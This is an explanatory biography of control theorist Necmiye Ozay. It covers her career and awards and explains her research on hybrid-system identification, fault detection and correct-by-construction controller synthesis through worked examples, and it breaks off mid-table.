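# Necmiye Ozay: career and research in control theory

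## Education, appointments and awards

Necmiye Ozay is a control theorist at the University of Michigan, where she holds professorships in robotics and in electrical engineering and computer science. Control theory is the mathematics of making a machine or process do what its designers want by measuring what it does and adjusting it in response. Control theorists design the rules for these adjustments and prove what the rules can guarantee.

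In cruise control, the driver sets a speed, a sensor measures the actual speed, and a computer adjusts the throttle. The computer's rule is called a *feedback controller* because it uses the measured result of its last action to choose the next one. A simple rule sets the throttle to u = u₀ + k(r − v), where r is the set speed, v is the measured speed, u₀ is the throttle that holds r on a flat road, and k is how strongly the controller reacts to an error. On an uphill slope u₀ is too small, so the car settles a little below r, where the extra throttle k(r − v) makes up for the slope. A larger k shrinks the gap, but because the engine responds with a delay, too large a k makes the speed swing above and below r. Adding a term that accumulates the error over time removes the gap on a steady slope. Much of a control theorist's work is choosing such rules and proving that they behave well for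 every slope, load and headwind within stated limits.

A *hybrid system* combines continuous motion with discrete switches between modes. A car's speed varies smoothly, but when the gearbox shifts from third gear to fourth, the same throttle opening produces a different acceleration. Adaptive cruise control adds more modes, holding a set speed on a clear road and a distance behind a slower car. Switching makes the mathematics harder because a controller that is stable in each mode alone can still become unstable if the switches happen at bad moments.

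The car is also a *cyber-physical system*, a physical machine or network controlled by software that senses and acts on it. A programming error or a false sensor reading can cause a collision.

An engineer designing the controller needs to know how speed responds to throttle. *System identification* means estimating a mathematical model of a system from its measured inputs and outputs, here a recording of throttle and speed over a drive. If the recording does not show which gear the car was in, the engineer has to work out the gears and the equation for each gear at the same time.

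The controller also needs a goal, given as a *formal specification*, which is a requirement written in mathematics or logic so that an algorithm can check it. "The gap to the car in front is always at least two seconds, and whenever the road stays clear the speed eventually comes within one kilometre per hour of the set speed" can be written this way because each part is either true or false for any given drive, whereas "Drive safely" is too vague.

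### Posts

Ozay earned a bachelor's degree in electrical and electronics engineering from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 2004. She then earned a master's degree in electrical engineering from the Pennsylvania State University in 2006 and a doctorate in the same subject from Northeastern University in Boston in 2010. Her dissertation was on the identification of hybrid systems. From 2010 to 2013 she was a postdoctoral scholar in Control and Dynamical Systems at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). These dates come from her own University of Michigan biography.

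Ozay joined the University of Michigan in autumn 2013, in the Electrical and Computer Engineering division of the Electrical Engineering and Computer Science department. She was one of four new faculty members in the division that academic year, along with Lee, Mathieu and Peterson, according to the news list on the university's *Necmiye Ozay* page. Ozay, Mathieu and Peterson all later won the university's main award for younger faculty.

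In May 2019, the Regents, the University of Michigan's governing board, approved Ozay's promotion to associate professor with tenure, a permanent appointment that American universities usually grant after a probationary period as an assistant professor. The university's *Congratulations to promoted Robotics faculty of 2019* (2019) lists her among the core robotics faculty.

The Regents approved Ozay's second promotion, to full professor, on 15 May 2025, effective 25 August 2025, as the University of Michigan's *Recommendations for Promotions* (2025) shows. University pages disagree about her rank in the early 2020s. The University of Michigan's *Necmiye Ozay receives IEEE CSS Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize*, an announcement about a prize ceremony in December 2021, gives her title as "Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering", probably because Americans often address faculty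 of every rank as "Professor". Weeks later, a short notice from Caltech, *Necmiye Ozay Receives IEEE CSS Young Researcher Prize* (Peltz, 2022), correctly described her as an associate professor.

Her promotion covered two appointments, one with tenure in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and a robotics professorship without tenure, according to the University of Michigan's *Regents approve faculty promotions*. Michigan's list includes many such pairs, in which a person holds tenure in a home department and a further title in another.

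From 2023 to 2025 Ozay was also the first holder of the Chen-Luan Family Faculty Development Professorship in ECE. Enke Chen and Huiyi Luan funded it in honour of Stéphane Lafortune, a long-serving professor in the division. Ozay held it almost entirely as an associate professor, since she was promoted in 2025.

In 2025 she became Senior Associate Chair of ECE, and her biography, which includes honours from 2026, lists the post as current. The division also had a new chair that year, Dennis Sylvester (University of Michigan, *2025 Year in Review inside ECE*, 2025). Ozay also belongs to the Michigan Controls Group and to two university institutes, one for data and AI and one for computational science.

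### Research grants

Ozay's awards include grants for future research and prizes for completed work. The grants came from four federal agencies between 2014 and 2018, while she was an assistant professor.

The first was the 2014 Young Faculty Award from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which finances speculative research for the US military. The programme concentrates on people without tenure, especially those the agency has not funded before. According to DARPA's *Young Faculty Award* page, the agency wants to develop scientists who will spend a significant part of their careers on defence and national security. Besides funding, DARPA (2013) promised to pair each researcher in the 2014 round with one of its programme managers, who would act as a mentor and explain the military's technical needs. The topics ranged from biology to manufacturing, and Michigan's announcement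 placed Ozay's award in research on cyber and physical systems.

Ozay received three more awards in 2016, including the CAREER award of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. Her project was again on cyber-physical systems. The CAREER programme gives more weight to teaching than DARPA's award does. It supports research, teaching and the integration of the two, according to ASU News' *From cyberspace to outer space, 7 ASU engineering faculty earn NSF Awards* (2025), an article on a later round.

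Ozay's second award of 2016 was a NASA Early Career Faculty grant for "Run-time Anomaly Detection and Mitigation in Information-Rich Cyber-Physical Systems". NASA chose proposals from eight universities in that round. One topic in its call was the verification and validation of autonomous systems, meaning ways to establish that a machine acting without an operator will do what it should.

In the cruise-control example, run-time anomaly detection means checking the sensor readings against a model while the car is on the road. If the throttle is wide open on level ground but the speed sensor reports that the car is slowing down, then the sensor, the engine or the connection between them has failed. Mitigation is the software's response, such as ignoring the suspect sensor or handing control back to the driver. A spacecraft has more sensors and often nobody aboard to take over. When the project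 began, Michigan's announcement predicted that future space missions would use the work.

DARPA gave Ozay a Director's Fellowship in the same year. The university's later announcements list it together with the Young Faculty Award.

The last of the grants was the 2018 Young Investigator Award from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds research for the US Navy and Marine Corps. It supported Ozay's work on how autonomous vehicles adapt to wide-ranging changes. Such changes are a problem when controllers are designed from models, because a guarantee about a vehicle holds only while the model fits the vehicle and its surroundings.

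Such grants matter to a young research group mostly because they pay for people. They cover stipends for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, laboratory equipment and other project costs, and are typically $750,000 over three years, according to MIT's *Chuchu Fan named to 2025 Young Innovators Program*. The Office of Naval Research's *Best and Brightest* (2022) reported nearly $17.5 million for 25 recipients, or about $700,000 each. Both figures come from later rounds, so they indicate only the approximate size of Ozay's grant.

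### Prizes for research, teaching and service

Michigan's College of Engineering gave Ozay its 1938E Award in 2018, the year of the Navy grant. The college describes the recipient of this teaching award as "an outstanding teacher in both elementary and advanced courses". The University of Michigan's *Education Awards*, a list of ECE faculty honours, shows only one other recipient, Sylvester, in 2004.

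Ozay received the 2019 Henry Russel Award, the University of Michigan's highest honour for early- and mid-career faculty, which is given for both research and teaching. The award is open to every discipline, and the other recipients that year were an ecologist, a roboticist and a musician. According to the university's *Henry Russel Award* page, there are currently four awards of $5,000, and candidates above the rank of assistant professor can have spent at most six years on Michigan's tenure track. The university announces the recipients in autumn and presents the awards the following winter, which is why some accounts date Ozay's award to 2018 and others to 2019. She has also received the college's Ted Kennedy Family Team Excellence Award for group work.

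In 2021 Ozay won her main international prize, the Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize. The Control Systems Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest professional body in the field, awards it each year to one person under 40 for research in systems and control. On its *Necmiye Ozay* page, the society says she received the prize for "fundamental contributions to control and identification of hybrid and cyber-physical systems". This covers both identification, the subject of her doctorate, and the control problems she took up afterwards.

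The prize's criteria include promise and practical effect as well as finished research. As evidence of practical effect, Michigan cited collaborations with United Technologies Aerospace Systems, Toyota Research Institute and Ford in its announcement. These collaborations show that the companies found the work worth their time, but not how much of it reached their products. Michigan also said the research has "become part of real-life systems" but gave no example of a product.

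IEEE later made her a Fellow, its highest grade of membership, in the class of 2026 with the same citation. The University of Michigan robotics department's profile, *Necmiye Ozay*, lists the honour under 2025, while her biography lists it under 2026, probably because IEEE announces each class shortly before its year begins. The profile also lists the College of Engineering's H. Scott Fogler Award for Professional Leadership and Service under 2026.

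Her papers have won prizes, including a student paper award in 2008, a journal's prize for 2014 to 2016, and another student paper award in 2025.

### Service to the field

The Fogler Award recognises academic work that outsiders rarely see, such as organising conferences. Researchers in control and computing publish much of their work at annual conferences, which other researchers run without a permanent staff of editors. Programme chairs oversee the reviewing and decide which papers to accept, and a general chair is responsible for the whole event.

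The conferences Ozay has co-chaired follow the direction of her research fairly closely. In 2019 she co-chaired Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC), where control theorists meet computer scientists who verify software. She was programme co-chair of the International Federation of Automatic Control's conference on Analysis and Design of Hybrid Systems (ADHS) in 2021 and of the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems (ICCPS) in 2024.

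In 2025 she was general chair of the seventh Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC), a conference series that brings together control theory, machine learning and optimisation. The series aims partly to rework the foundations of these fields for machines that produce very large amounts of sensor data in real time. About 300 researchers attended the 2025 meeting in Ann Arbor from 4 to 6 June, and her Michigan colleagues Laura Balzano and Dimitra Panagou were programme co-chairs.

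Ozay is an associate editor of *Automatica*, the *Journal of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems* and *Nonlinear Analysis: Hybrid Systems*, which had earlier awarded its prize to one of her papers. An associate editor finds reviewers for a submission, weighs their reports and recommends a decision. In 2011, a year after her doctorate, the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* named her an outstanding reviewer.

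She sits on the Control Systems Society's technical committees for hybrid systems and for robust and complex systems. She has been the society's vice-president for member activities since 2025, the year she also became a full professor and joined the leadership of ECE.

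## Doctoral research: identifying switching systems from data

Ozay's dissertation at Northeastern, "Convex Relaxations for Robust Identification of Hybrid Models", is about data that come from several submodels, such as a recording of a car's drive in which nobody noted the gears. The engineer knows neither the submodels nor the times at which the system switched between them. A convex optimisation problem is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that moves steadily downhill reaches the best answer. A convex relaxation is a convex problem solved in place of a much harder one.

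Mario Sznaier, a control theorist in Northeastern's Electrical and Computer Engineering department, supervised the work. Ozay's other regular co-authors were Octavia Camps, of the same department, and Constantino Lagoa, an electrical engineer at Penn State, where Ozay had earned her master's degree. She had already published with Camps in 2006, on recognising human activities from silhouettes, and with Sznaier and Lagoa in 2007, on control.

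Many of the group's test cases came from video. Sznaier and Camps argued in *The Role of Dynamics in Computer Vision and Image Processing* that fairly small dynamic models can hold most of the useful information in image data. On this view, a video is a recording of a system, and a cut to a new scene is a switch.

### The switched model

The dissertation work uses the switched autoregressive model with external inputs:

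y(t) = a₁(σₜ)y(t−1) + … + aₙ(σₜ)y(t−n) + c₁(σₜ)u(t−1) + … + cₘ(σₜ)u(t−m) + f(σₜ) + η(t), with |η(t)| ≤ ε

For the car, y is the speed, u is the throttle and σₜ is the gear at time t. Each gear has its own coefficients a, c and f. "Autoregressive" means the model predicts y from past values of y. The noise η can take any value up to the limit ε, and the method assumes nothing about which values are likely. Control theorists call this a *set-membership* approach because it keeps the set of all models that could have produced the data. In shorter form, the equation is y(t) = p(σₜ)ᵀr(t) + η(t), where r(t) lists the past outputs and inputs and a constant 1, and p lists the coefficients.

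The engineer could fit each gear separately if she knew which one was active at every instant, or find the gear that fits each data point if she knew the coefficients. Without either, she has to sort the points and fit the submodels together. *Identification of switched linear systems via sparse optimization*, a parallel line of work, gives this mixing of the data as the main difficulty. With two submodels and 100 data points, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to sort the points. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the data grow.

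A model with a separate submodel for every data point fits any recording perfectly but is useless. The engineer therefore looks for a model that explains the data with the fewest switches or the fewest submodels.

### Sparsification: the fewest switches

*A Sparsification Approach to Set Membership Identification*, by Ozay, Sznaier and colleagues, addresses both versions. It won the Best Student Paper Award at the 2008 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, according to the University of Michigan's *Publications* page. The method for finding the fewest switches has four steps.

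1. Let the coefficients take a new value p(t) at every instant, subject only to the noise limit |y(t) − r(t)ᵀp(t)| ≤ ε. These constraints are linear, so they cause no difficulty.
2. Form the differences g(t) = p(t+1) − p(t). A difference is zero unless the system switches, so the fewest switches means the fewest non-zero differences. A sequence that is mostly zeros is called sparse, hence "sparsification".
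3. Replace the count of non-zero differences by the sum of their sizes, where the size of g(t) is its largest entry in absolute value. The count is hard to minimise because it jumps from 0 to 1 however small the change is. The sum is convex, and the paper proves that it is the closest convex function lying below the count when no difference is larger than 1.
4. Solve the problem again with new weights. A difference of size z gets the weight 1/(z + δ), where δ is a small constant, so small differences become expensive and shrink to zero. About five rounds are usually enough.

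For example, suppose y = a + noise, where the noise has magnitude at most 0.1, and the data are 1.0, 1.1, 0.95, 2.0, 2.1, 1.95. Each reading y is consistent with values of a from y − 0.1 to y + 0.1, so the first three readings together are consistent with any a in [1.0, 1.05]. The fourth would need a to be at least 1.9, so a must have switched. The last three are all consistent with any a in [2.0, 2.05], so one switch is enough to explain the data.

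More than one sequence can minimize the convex sum in step 3. The smallest possible sum is 0.95, the distance from 1.05 to 2.0. A single jump after the third reading gives that total, but so does the sequence 1.05, 1.05, 1.05, 1.95, 2.0, 2.0, which changes twice. Suppose the computer returns the second sequence. With δ = 0.01, the change of 0.90 gets a weight of about 1.1 in the next round, and the change of 0.05 gets about 16.7. The weighted sum is then about 1.82 for the two changes and 1.04 for the single jump, so the computer returns the single jump.

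Because the limit here applies to the noise at each instant, a simpler method is also exact. It starts a segment at the first data point and extends it for as long as one set of coefficients fits every point in it. When none does, it records a switch and starts a new segment. Ozay and colleagues proved that this greedy procedure always finds the smallest possible number of switches. If a greedy segment begins inside a segment of an optimal solution, the optimal segment's coefficients fit all of its remaining points, so the greedy segment ends no earlier. With each segment, the greedy procedure therefore gets at least as far through the data as the optimal solution, so it cannot need more switches.

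The journal version, *A Sparsification Approach to Set Membership Identification of Switched Affine Systems* (2011), distinguishes this case from the general one, in which the engineer knows only that the whole noise sequence lies in some convex set, for example because its total energy is limited. The general problem is again NP-hard, so she has to rely on the relaxation.

Even the exact guarantee covers only the smallest number of switches that could explain the data, and the real number may be higher. If the noise limit in the example were 0.6, a constant a of 1.5 would fit all six readings, and the method would find no switch. The greedy procedure can also place a switch too late, because it extends each segment as far as it can.

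Finding the fewest submodels is harder. If the invented data went back to readings near 1.0, there would be two switches but still only two submodels. To find the fewest submodels, the 2008 method looks for the one set of coefficients that fits as many points as possible, removes those points and repeats. It can overestimate the number, because an early submodel may take points that belong to a later one. In a test on 100 random systems with three submodels each, its estimate was wrong by 1.93 on average, which is a large error but smaller than those of an algebraic method (2.18) and an earlier bounded-error method (4.07).

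The group also tried the fewest-switches method on video. They compressed each frame to a few numbers, modelled how those numbers changed over time, and treated each switch as a change of scene. On two clips, one of a mountain and one of a family, the method correctly identified whether two frames belonged to the same scene for 99.7% and 99.5% of frame pairs. The next-best method, which used the video's compression data, scored 98.2% and 94.8%, even though the researchers had tuned its seven settings by hand to get the best results.

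Two further sequences tested whether the method could detect a change in motion alone. One joined a patch of drifting smoke to another patch of the same smoke turned on its side, and the other showed a river flowing forwards and then backwards. The frames looked alike before and after each change, so there was little except motion to go on. The sparsification method found both changes, while the compression-based method and one that compared brightness histograms missed them. Four short sequences are a small test, but these two results support the argument for dynamic models quite directly.

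### Moments: a known number of submodels

Sometimes the engineer knows how many submodels there are, as with a five-speed gearbox. *Robust identification of switched affine systems via moments-based convex optimization* (Ozay, Lagoa and Sznaier, 2009) uses that number to avoid sorting the data. It builds on an algebraic idea that Vidal and colleagues had proposed for noise-free data.

In the invented example with two submodels, a₁ and a₂, every noise-free reading y equals one or the other, so (y − a₁)(y − a₂) = 0 whichever submodel is active. Expanding this gives y² − (a₁ + a₂)y + a₁a₂ = 0, with the same coefficients for every reading. If each reading supplies a row (y², y, 1) of a matrix, all the rows satisfy the same linear equation, so the matrix has rank at most 2 instead of 3. Finding the coefficients of that equation gives a polynomial whose roots are a₁ and a₂.

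This fails when the readings are noisy, because the true row is ((y − η)², y − η, 1) and η is unknown. The engineer has to find noise values within the limit that lower the matrix's rank. For the six readings, one choice of noise values leaves only 1.02 and 2.02 after subtraction, and these are the roots of x² − 3.04x + 2.0604 = 0. But the search is not convex, because it involves both η and η².

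The 2009 method replaces η and η² by numbers m₁ and m₂, and requires these to be the averages, or *moments*, of η and η² under some probability distribution on [−ε, ε]. For two submodels this means m₁² ≤ m₂ ≤ ε², which is a convex condition. Ozay and Sznaier explain in *Hybrid System Identification with Faulty Measurements and its Application to Activity Analysis* why this replacement loses nothing. If a continuous function of η averages to zero over the interval, it must equal zero at some point there, and that point is an admissible noise value.

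The rank condition is still not convex, so the method relaxes it to a convex one and solves a series of semidefinite programs, which are convex problems whose unknowns form matrices. This last step is not guaranteed to work in general. If the rank does not come down, the engineer cannot tell whether no model exists or the relaxation was too weak.

Sparsification works best when switches are rare, and it can be used without knowing the number of submodels. The moment method requires that number but does not penalise switching, so the system may switch at every step. Its computation grows quickly because the matrix has a row for every data point and a column for every product of the variables of degree up to the number of submodels. A model with two past outputs and one input needs 10 columns for two submodels and 56 for five. *Identification of switched autoregressive exogenous systems from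 large noisy datasets* (2020) reports that this growth makes methods based on polynomial optimisation unusable on large datasets.

Ozay and Sznaier's paper, which they presented in 2011 after Ozay had moved to Caltech, also deals with momentary sensor failures. An ordinary method would add a submodel to explain a false reading. Theirs adds a correction matrix to the data and keeps as many of the matrix's rows as possible at zero, so that it corrects only a few readings. They tested it on 55 frames of a person walking, bending down and walking on, with heavy noise added to three frames. They specified in advance that there were two activities. Using only the horizontal position of the body, the method separated the activities and identified the corrupted frames, while the algebraic method failed.

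Convex relaxations are no longer the obvious choice for small problems. *Global optimization for low-dimensional switching linear regression and bounded-error estimation* (2017) reports higher accuracy from a search that divides up the range of possible coefficients and discards the parts that cannot contain the best answer, though this is practical only when there are few coefficients. Another limit of Ozay's methods is that they recover when the system switched, but not the rule that made it switch. An engineer needs that rule to predict the next switch. *Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations* (Iwasaki, Teng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the submodels and the switching rule together, again with convex relaxations.

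### Model invalidation and fault detection

Since most of these algorithms rely on relaxations or rules of thumb, an engineer should test the resulting model on new data. *Model invalidation* means proving that no behaviour the model allows could have produced the data. Suppose the model allows a to be either 1.02 or 2.02, with noise of at most 0.1. A new reading of 1.5 would need noise of 0.48 or −0.52, so the model is invalid. A reading of 1.05 is consistent with the model but does not prove it right, since other models allow that reading too.

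The check is harder when the model's equation includes past outputs. An error in one sensor reading then affects the next several predictions, so the engineer cannot test the readings one by one, and she still does not know the modes. *Model (in)validation of switched ARX systems with unknown switches* (Ozay, Sznaier and Lagoa, 2010) gives exact conditions for deciding whether the data are consistent with the model. The procedure solves a series of convex problems with larger and larger matrices. If it meets one of two stopping conditions, it proves either that the model is invalid or that the data are consistent with it, but the matrices may grow large before that happens.

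At Michigan, Ozay and Farshad Harirchi turned the same test into a fault detector, which raises an alarm when the latest data invalidate the model of a healthy machine. *Model Invalidation for Switched Affine Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2015) expresses the test as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints and some unknowns that must be whole numbers. The whole numbers record which mode is active. Commercial and academic software solves such problems well. The engineer does not have to list the possible faults in advance, which is useful because a machine can fail or be attacked in so many ways.

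However, the program grows with every new reading, and a detector running in real time cannot keep the whole history. In *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Harirchi and Ozay (2016) showed when a short window of recent readings is enough. A fault is *T-detectable* if no recording of length T could have come from both the healthy system and the faulty one. The detector then needs only the last T readings, and it detects the fault at most T steps after it begins.

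Suppose the healthy value is 1.0, with noise of at most 0.1, so that healthy readings never exceed 1.1. If a fault moves the value to 1.3, every faulty reading is at least 1.2, and the first one reveals the fault. If the fault moves the value only to 1.15, the readings can stay between 1.05 and 1.1 indefinitely, and no window of readings is long enough to guarantee detection. Harirchi and Ozay acknowledge that such a window exists only for a limited class of systems and faults. They extend this class somewhat by using knowledge of the order in which a fault's modes can occur. Their examples are heating and cooling systems in buildings. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation* (2017) also identifies which of several faults has occurred, with limits on the delay.

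These guarantees hold only if the noise limit is right. If it is too low, the detector raises false alarms on a healthy machine, and if it is too high, real faults pass as noise.

### Identification under bounded noise

In 2025, Ozay returned to bounded noise and asked the more basic question of how much data identification needs. In *System Identification Under Bounded Noise*, Zeng, Yu and Ozay (2025) studied how to estimate the matrix A of a single linear system without switching, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + w(t), from one recording of the state x. They assumed that the system is stable and starts at zero, and that the noise w is independent from one step to the next, averages zero and never exceeds a known limit. They also assumed that the noise does not concentrate at the limit, meaning that the chance of a value within ε of it is at most a constant times ε.

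The usual method is *ordinary least squares*, which picks the A with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of samples. No method can improve on that rate when the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve and has no upper limit. When the noise is bounded, set-membership estimation achieves 1/T, as Li and colleagues showed in 2024. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data with least squares and about ten times as much with set membership.

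The earlier example of the constant a shows why the methods differ. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. Least squares averages the readings, and the errors cancel slowly. Set membership uses the highest and lowest readings, since a must be at least the highest minus 0.1 and at most the lowest plus 0.1. The lower bound comes within 0.001 of the true value once one reading has noise above 0.099, which happens about once in 200 readings. Making the bound ten times as precise takes about ten times as many readings.

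Zeng and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no method's error can shrink faster than 1/T. Their proof compares recordings from two systems whose parameters differ by a small amount ε. With bounded noise, the difference between the two recordings' probabilities grows at most in proportion to Tε, so telling them apart takes at least about 1/ε samples. They also proved, only for systems with a single state variable, that the error of least squares still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T when the noise is bounded.

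In a simulation with four state variables, least squares again converged more slowly. The researchers also tried two combinations of the methods. One moves the least-squares estimate to the nearest point in the set of models consistent with the data, and the other minimises the squared errors within that set. Both were as accurate as least squares when data were scarce and converged at the faster rate as data accumulated.

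The faster rate depends on knowing the noise limit closely. If the engineer sets the limit at 0.2 when the noise never exceeds 0.1, the set of consistent models stops shrinking before it reaches a single model, however much data there is, while least squares keeps improving. In *Beyond Bounded Noise*, Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for this limit by instead bounding the noise's sample covariance, a measure of its overall spread. Their set then contains the true parameters with high probability instead of with certainty.

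## Controllers built from formal specifications, from Caltech to Michigan

After her doctorate, Ozay turned from learning models to designing controllers that come with a proof. She began this work at Caltech with Richard Murray, a control theorist whose group was studying aircraft systems with advice from United Technologies. The Automotive Research Center's *Necmiye Ozay Advances Frontiers of Algorithm Design* (2019) traces her interest to the aerospace industry, where engineers must verify every piece of software in an airplane or helicopter. More autonomous aircraft carry more software, so engineers need algorithms to help verify it.

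In *correct-by-construction synthesis*, an algorithm computes a controller from a model of the system and a formal specification, and the controlled model provably meets the specification. Verification instead checks an existing controller, which engineers revise and check again if it fails.

Ufuk Topcu, who was also at Caltech, co-wrote most of Ozay's papers on the subject from these years. Huan Xu worked with both of them on electric power for aircraft and thanked them as "fantastic mentors" in a Caltech doctoral thesis (Xu, 2013). Jun Liu worked with Murray, Topcu and Ozay in 2012 on controllers that switch a system between modes, and later with Ozay on robustness. Pierluigi Nuzzo, at Berkeley, was first author of a joint paper on designing an aircraft's power network together with its controller. Xu, Topcu and Murray also applied synthesis to aircraft power without Ozay in *Specification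 and Synthesis of Reactive Protocols for Aircraft Electric Power Distribution*.

### An aircraft's power supply as a game

A passenger aircraft has generators on its engines and a spare one on an auxiliary power unit. The generators feed *buses*, the conductors that supply groups of loads such as lighting and navigation. Electrically operated switches called *contactors* connect generators to buses and buses to each other. When a generator fails, the controller must open and close contactors to keep the essential buses powered. In *A Contract-Based Methodology for Aircraft Electric Power System Design* (2014), Nuzzo, Xu and colleagues complain that engineers mostly write the requirements for such systems as ordinary text, so mistakes surface in late, expensive tests.

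One requirement is that two generators must never feed the same AC bus at once, because this can damage them. *Temporal logic*, a logic for statements about sequences of events, can express it exactly. Its operators include □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). Let L mean that the contactor from the left generator to the left bus is closed, and A that the contactor from the auxiliary generator to the same bus is closed. The requirement for these two generators is then

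□¬(L ∧ A)

or "at every step, L and A are not both true". The generators can also meet by a longer route. If T is the contactor between the left and right buses and R is the one from the right generator to the right bus, the engineer adds □¬(L ∧ T ∧ R). The full specification has one such formula for every path that could join two generators.

A controller could satisfy all of these formulas by leaving every contactor open. The specification therefore also requires the buses to have power, which no controller can provide if every generator has failed. For this reason, Nuzzo and colleagues write the specification as an implication, in which the requirements must hold only if the assumptions about failures do. Their worked example has three generators and two rectifiers, which convert AC to DC, so there are 32 combinations of healthy and failed components. They assume that at least one generator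 and one rectifier still work, which leaves 7 × 3 = 21 combinations. The other 11 have a total probability of about 4 in 100 million, which exceeds the design target of one in a billion. The team met the target only with a network that had more components.

The algorithm treats synthesis as a game between the controller and its opponent, the environment. At each step the environment chooses which components fail, within the assumptions, and the controller responds by setting the contactors. The controller wins if the requirements hold forever. For an "always" requirement, the algorithm starts with every state that meets the requirement now. It discards any state where the environment can choose failures for which no contactor setting keeps the system within the remaining states, and repeats this until no more states need to be discarded. The controller is then a list of contactor settings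 that keep the system within the states that are left. Requirements with "eventually" need several nested loops of this kind.

For the example network, the computation took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary computer and produced a controller with 32 states. Splitting the problem into AC and DC parts, using a method Ozay, Topcu and Murray had introduced in 2011, produced two controllers, one with 4 states and one with 8.

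Linear temporal logic, the version used here, describes the order of events but not their timing in milliseconds. Nuzzo and colleagues therefore used simulation to test whether the voltage on an essential DC bus would ever be out of range for more than 70 milliseconds, the limit. With a controller that reacted every 20 milliseconds and contactors that took another 20 to move, the worst sequence of failures broke the limit. The controller had to react within 6.5 milliseconds to be safe. This problem did not appear in the logical proof, which was based on the assumption that contactors move instantly. The method can include contactor delays, but this requires more variables.

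Aircraft engineers seldom know temporal logic, which makes these methods hard for them to use. The Caltech group designed a small language in which engineers write commands such as "noparallel" and name the generators involved, and software writes the formulas. Xu, Ozay and colleagues (2014), in *A Domain-Specific Language for Reactive Control Protocols of Aircraft Electric Power Systems*, listed design for certification among the practical uses. The group also built a laboratory testbed for synthesised power controllers and presented it in 2013.

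### Finite abstraction and TuLiP

A contactor is either open or closed, but a car's speed and its gap to the next car can take infinitely many values. To play the same game with a car, the algorithm needs a *finite abstraction*, a model with finitely many states that represents the continuous system. The engineer divides the range of each quantity into cells and treats each cell as one state. For each cell and each control input, the algorithm adds a transition to every cell the car could reach in the next time step.

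Suppose the cells are one metre wide, the car is 22 to 23 metres behind the car in front, and a certain throttle setting will shrink the gap by 1.6 to 1.8 metres. The new gap will be between 20.2 and 21.4 metres, so there are transitions to the cells 20–21 and 21–22, and the environment chooses between them. Because the transitions include everything the modelled car can do, a controller that wins against every choice also works on the continuous model.

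In 2011, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu, Ozay and two colleagues presented *TuLiP* (Temporal Logic Planning), a free software toolbox that carries out the whole procedure. The user supplies a specification and a linear model with bounded disturbances, and TuLiP computes the abstraction, solves the resulting game and returns a controller. If none exists, it returns the starting states from which the environment can force a violation. Several earlier tools guaranteed correctness only in an environment known in advance.

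The main objection to this approach is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model. With ten cells per quantity, three quantities give 1,000 states and six give a million. The logic also adds to the computing time, which can grow as an exponential of an exponential for unrestricted linear temporal logic.

TuLiP's developers addressed this problem in two ways. First, they accepted only formulas in a restricted form called GR(1), which allows initial conditions, conditions that must always hold and conditions that must hold again and again. The computing time is then polynomial in the number of states, though that number still grows exponentially. Second, they used a *receding horizon*, which Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray had introduced the year before. The controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans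 again. The short plans have to fit together to keep the guarantee, and the user needs a condition that holds at the start of every one.

The replies helped only partly, because autonomous driving involved too many states for TuLiP to find this condition automatically. The user had to work it out by hand with hints from the software, and TuLiP could then check that it was sufficient. Development continued after Ozay left Caltech, and she co-wrote the tutorial *Control design for hybrid systems with TuLiP* (2016) with Filippidis, Dathathri and colleagues.

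### Robustness margins

In *Finite abstractions with robustness margins for temporal logic-based control synthesis* (2016), Liu and Ozay extended these guarantees to machines that differ somewhat from their models. The paper won the prize of the journal *Nonlinear Analysis: Hybrid Systems*. The prize goes to an outstanding paper from the three years before each world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, according to the University of Waterloo, where Liu has his laboratory.

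Their method builds the possible errors into the abstraction. In the gap example, suppose errors in the model and the distance sensor can together shift the result by 0.3 metres. The new gap may then be anywhere from 19.9 to 21.7 metres, so the algorithm adds a third transition, to the cell 19–20. A controller that wins the enlarged game is correct for every car and sensor within the margin. A gap that is safe at each half-second reading could still be too small between readings, so the algorithm also tightens the safety requirement enough to rule this out.

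The margin limits the controller's choices. If the smallest acceptable gap is 20 metres, the new transition leads to an unsafe cell, so the controller can no longer use that throttle setting and has to slow down earlier. Larger margins may give the environment so many moves that the controller cannot win.

Some of these moves are *spurious*, meaning that the real system could never make them. They appear in the abstraction because the algorithm overestimates where the system can go. In *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation*, Li, Liu and Ozay (2015) observed that most methods use one formula to bound the motion everywhere, which is too cautious in many places. They computed local bounds instead, to reduce the number of spurious moves. A finer grid also helps. If a robust controller exists, a fine enough abstraction will yield a controller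 too, though perhaps a less robust one. But a finer grid has more cells, so greater robustness requires more computation.

### Controlled invariant sets

One way to avoid the grid for safety requirements is to use a *controlled invariant set*, a set of states that a controller can keep the system inside forever under any allowed disturbance. If every state in the set is safe, a car that starts in it can stay safe.

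Suppose that at each step the gap between two cars shrinks by the closing speed, and braking then cuts the closing speed by at most 1. A collision means a gap below zero. At a closing speed of 3, a gap of 5 is safe now, but even with full braking it falls to 2, then 0, then −1. The states with a gap of at least zero therefore do not form a controlled invariant set, even though each is safe at the moment.

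The algorithm finds the set by repeated elimination. If X is the set of states still under consideration, each round keeps only the states in X from which some input leads back into X under every allowed disturbance. The smallest gap that survives each round depends on the closing speed:

| Round | Closing speed 1 | Closing speed 2 | Closing speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
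| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

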